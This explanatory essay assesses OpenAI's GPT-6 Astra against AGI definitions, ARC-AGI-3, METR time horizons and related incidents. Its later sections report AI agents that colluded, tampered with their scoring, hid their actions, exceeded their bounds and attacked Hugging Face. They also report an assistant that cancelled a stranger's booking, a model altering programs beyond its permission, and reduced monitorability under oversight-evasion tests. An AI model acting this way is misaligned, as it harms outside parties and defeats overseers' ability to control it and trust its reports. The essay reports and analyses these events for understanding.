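Gary Marcus, who had already disputed the claim that ordinary chatbots are AGI, replied to Huang within hours. He complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have drawn up a list of ten demanding tasks, and they would accept success at eight as strong evidence that a system is general. Marcus thinks Astra can do one or two.

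Marcus was more positive about the model itself. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum discussion, gleem quotes his first reaction that several reports suggested "a genuine advance". Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world made of symbols and rules, and he felt vindicated that Astra builds them.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The consultancy points out that he helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, but judged Astra by his own list of ten tasks. It argues that several of those tasks require something closer to superintelligence. The criticism has some force, since it is strange to define human-level ability by a standard that most people would fail. But Astra might not meet the earlier definition either, because that definition requires full marks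 in every domain. Astra would have to take the same tests to find out.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, assessed Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted and that there are no direct results for Astra on several of the proposed abilities. The only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models.

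OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Astra would therefore likely still fail at a good number of tasks if left alone with a computer.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Soon after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a possible solution to a famous problem about the equations that describe flowing liquids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it, so the discovery shouldn't count towards whether Astra is AGI. It might count under the Charter, though, because the Charter refers to "systems" in the plural.

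### A game without a rulebook

The strongest evidence for Astra's generality comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple computer games. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It therefore wants games that nobody has practised. The player sees a screen and some controls, but gets no rules and no statement of what counts as winning. A player has to:

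1. Try the controls and watch what changes.
2. Work out the rules, well enough to predict what the next action will do.
3. Identify the state of the game that counts as success.
4. Plan a series of actions that leads there, and revise the plan when something unexpected happens.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote itself compact notes in a notation it had made up, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves should come next. In a separate run with coding tools, it faced a maze with guards. It wrote a program to find a way through, then one to fight the guards, and then one to predict where moving patrols would go.

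ARC Prize measures a system's efficiency by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people take. It had about 500 members of the public play first, without selecting them for puzzle skill, and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its better software setup and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about 52 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

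The comparison doesn't count the thinking between actions, so a system can do an enormous amount of calculation before each move without lowering its measured efficiency. The human players also had a reason to be less careful, because they received $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, and $5 for every game they completed. With ten minutes a game, pressing a few buttons to see what happens makes more sense than considering each one. Even so, brute force can't explain Astra's result, because a program that tried every possibility would use far more actions than a person.

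### Why Astra has two scores

Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent on the private games, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes for itself, but any reasoning it doesn't write down is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the earlier conversation when it becomes too long.

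| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, Astra had the same difficulty as a detective who forgets everything overnight and has only a notebook. She might write down where each suspect was but leave out a theory she had already rejected, and waste the next morning on it. OpenAI had noticed this problem before it released Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, showed that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation greatly improved the results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

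The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also corrects a widespread comparison, which had appeared in The Next Web's own earlier coverage, between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent in that harness, which is still an eightfold improvement in a few months.

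Letting Astra keep its reasoning between moves is fair, despite what the headline implies, because people are also tested with their memories intact. The adapter score better indicates what a customer's system could do if it kept its reasoning, while the Standard score is more useful for comparing Astra with other companies' models. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra falls short of that. It doesn't accept the higher adapter score as proof of AGI either. When it launched the games, it said that a perfect result wouldn't establish AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life.

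### Finding an aim and setting one

ARC Prize lists "goal-setting" among the abilities its games test. It uses the term to mean identifying a target when the game gives few clues, which is different from an AI choosing its own goals.

ARC-AGI-3 rewards a system for working out the aim that a game's designer chose, and a system that substituted its own aim would make no progress. For example, someone playing an unfamiliar board game without the rulebook might notice that the other players groan whenever she captures a red piece, and conclude that she is supposed to capture the red ones. She would have discovered the inventor's aim, whereas if she decided to build a tower out of the pieces, the aim would be her own.

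Astra's result is therefore very weak evidence about unprompted goals. It is more informative about unprompted starts, because an assistant with a broad standing instruction also has to infer what to do. If someone tells a dot to be useful, for example, it has to work out what would be useful from her calendar and emails. A model that can infer the point of a strange game from a few moves may be good at this too.

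The games only partly resemble an assistant's work. A player who guesses correctly gets to advance, and the goal of the game stays the same. A user may not notice for weeks that an assistant has misunderstood her, and by then she may want something else. A bad move in a game also does almost no harm, while an assistant that sends an email to find out what happens may do real damage. And because someone has to start each game, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can play without instructions, not whether it would begin a task unprompted.

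### Task length and time horizons

METR's time horizon is a better measure of how many unprompted steps a model can take. METR times skilled people as they do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the person's time, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $b$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance of success is one half, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a horizon of four hours and $b=1$ should succeed at 80 percent of the tasks that take a person one hour, and at 20 percent of those that take 16 hours.

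METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, still before Astra, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

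A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long a model can run unattended. The model might finish the same task in 20 minutes, and even a very weak agent can run for a month if something keeps calling it, as OpenClaw's timer does. The horizon also doesn't indicate dependable work, because the model gets tasks of that length wrong half the time, and an employer would be unlikely to leave an assistant alone with jobs it fails that often.

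The measure does capture how much a model can do on one request. A task that takes a programmer two days involves hundreds of choices that nobody wrote down in advance, such as which file to open first or when to abandon an approach. Longer horizons therefore show that models can take more unprompted steps and still finish the task. They don't show whether a model would start a task on its own, because METR assigns every task.

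### What the agents did in July

The attack on Hugging Face began with tasks that OpenAI assigned to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI gave the tasks to many separate agents in closed environments and expected each agent to work alone. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended.

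The agents went far beyond these tasks. They found a way to exchange messages, divided up work and shared what they learned. Some tried to interfere with how their performance was scored, and others tried to hide part of what they were doing. Many got onto the internet and helped break into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

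People set up the test, wrote the tasks and started the AI agents, but nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or supervised them closely enough to stop them. A PBS headline describes the agents as hacking systems "without any input from humans". That is accurate if it means that the agents lacked close supervision and that nobody requested this particular attack, but it also wrongly suggests that there was no human purpose behind their activity.

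Most of what the agents did counts as unprompted steps, since each agent had a task and chose its own methods. Joining the attack is harder to classify. An agent that read another's message and put its own work aside to help had taken on a job that no person had given it, which looks more like an unprompted start. But the message was itself a prompt, written by an agent working on an assigned task, and the chain of messages led back to instructions written by OpenAI's staff.

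Other incidents were similar but smaller. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Meta disclosed one such case and blamed an outside testing firm for accidentally leaving Meta's model connected to the internet. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which worked their way around restrictions, from the other companies' incidents, which those companies traced to environments left open by mistake. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. It told ITPro, for *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, that nothing else it had found was as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and that some of it was closer to spam.

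Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a similar case involving an ordinary user. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled a stranger's reservation to make room. He would probably have refused this method if the assistant had mentioned it first.

### Whose aim the agents pursued

Several early accounts said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR examined what the agents had written and concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the program that scored them worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

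Either way, the break-in served an instrumental goal, because finding out how a scorer works helps in getting a high score. Many of the experts whom journalists consulted thought the models were pursuing a goal people had given them, by means nobody had foreseen (Live Science, *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it implies that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

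Others blamed the people in charge. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and called the security "extremely lax", according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, called the attack negligence. He sits on an OpenAI advisory council, though negligence is not the most flattering explanation for the company. John Thickstun of Cornell University suspects that the companies benefit from the more dramatic version of events. In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, he said that OpenAI has always had an interest in exaggerating what its systems can do.

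These experts are probably right that the agents didn't act from malice or a wish for independence, but it is less clear that people gave them the aim they pursued. OpenAI asked them to complete tasks, and when a task is impossible, getting a high score is a different aim. A student given an exam question with no solution can say so. If he instead breaks into the teacher's office to see how she will mark it, he is after the marks. His teacher set the question and has rewarded him with marks for years, but she never asked him to get them by whatever means he could.

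The agents' behaviour has two possible explanations of this kind. They may have treated the score as the best available sign of what OpenAI wanted, in which case they were carrying out their assignment badly. Or training may have left them with a tendency to pursue high scores whatever the assignment. OpenAI's developers wouldn't have intended that, because they reward high scores to get good work. Such a tendency would come close to an unprompted goal, though a much less dramatic one than machines have in films. Misra's comment fits both explanations, since training could produce either.

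An experiment could help separate them. Researchers could give agents the same tasks in a properly sealed environment and tell them, truthfully, which tasks are impossible and that nobody will score the results. The assignment would explain most of what happened in July if the agents reported the impossible tasks and stopped, but not if they kept investigating the scoring program.

For the people affected, what an agent can access may matter more than where its goal came from. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher at IIIT-Hyderabad, describes an agent that is told to cut a company's computing costs and shuts down systems the company needs. Anthony Aguirre, who opposes building autonomous general AI, worries that an agent could rent computers elsewhere to finish the work it was given, and that its developer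 might then be unable to switch it off.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI presented Astra partly as a response to the July attack. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters that the company had taken particular care to teach the model "to stay in bounds of what the user intended", Axios reported at the launch.

Before the month was over, OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to the company's own tests, in which the model didn't reliably stay within the scope it had permission to work in. For example, a model with permission to repair one program might also alter three others. This fault in how the model takes unprompted steps doesn't imply that it had aims of its own, and a model without such aims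 could still be too risky to release.

An agent's tendency to exceed its permissions is hard to remove because it is so close to the initiative customers pay for. An agent that does only what its instructions state will miss the meeting that has moved to Friday, but one that does whatever seems helpful may cancel a stranger's gym class. A day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was holding back for exceeding its permissions, the company launched dots, an assistant that looks for work without being asked. OpenAI relies on separate limits to control what dots does.

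Investigators may also find it harder to learn what future agents are trying to do. METR could judge the motive for the July attack because the agents had left a large record of their reasoning and messages. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors in tests of whether it could evade oversight. It called the decline in monitorability serious, but said Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. If later models reveal less of their reasoning, investigators could know that an agent had broken into a system but not whether it did so for the task, for the score or for some other reason.
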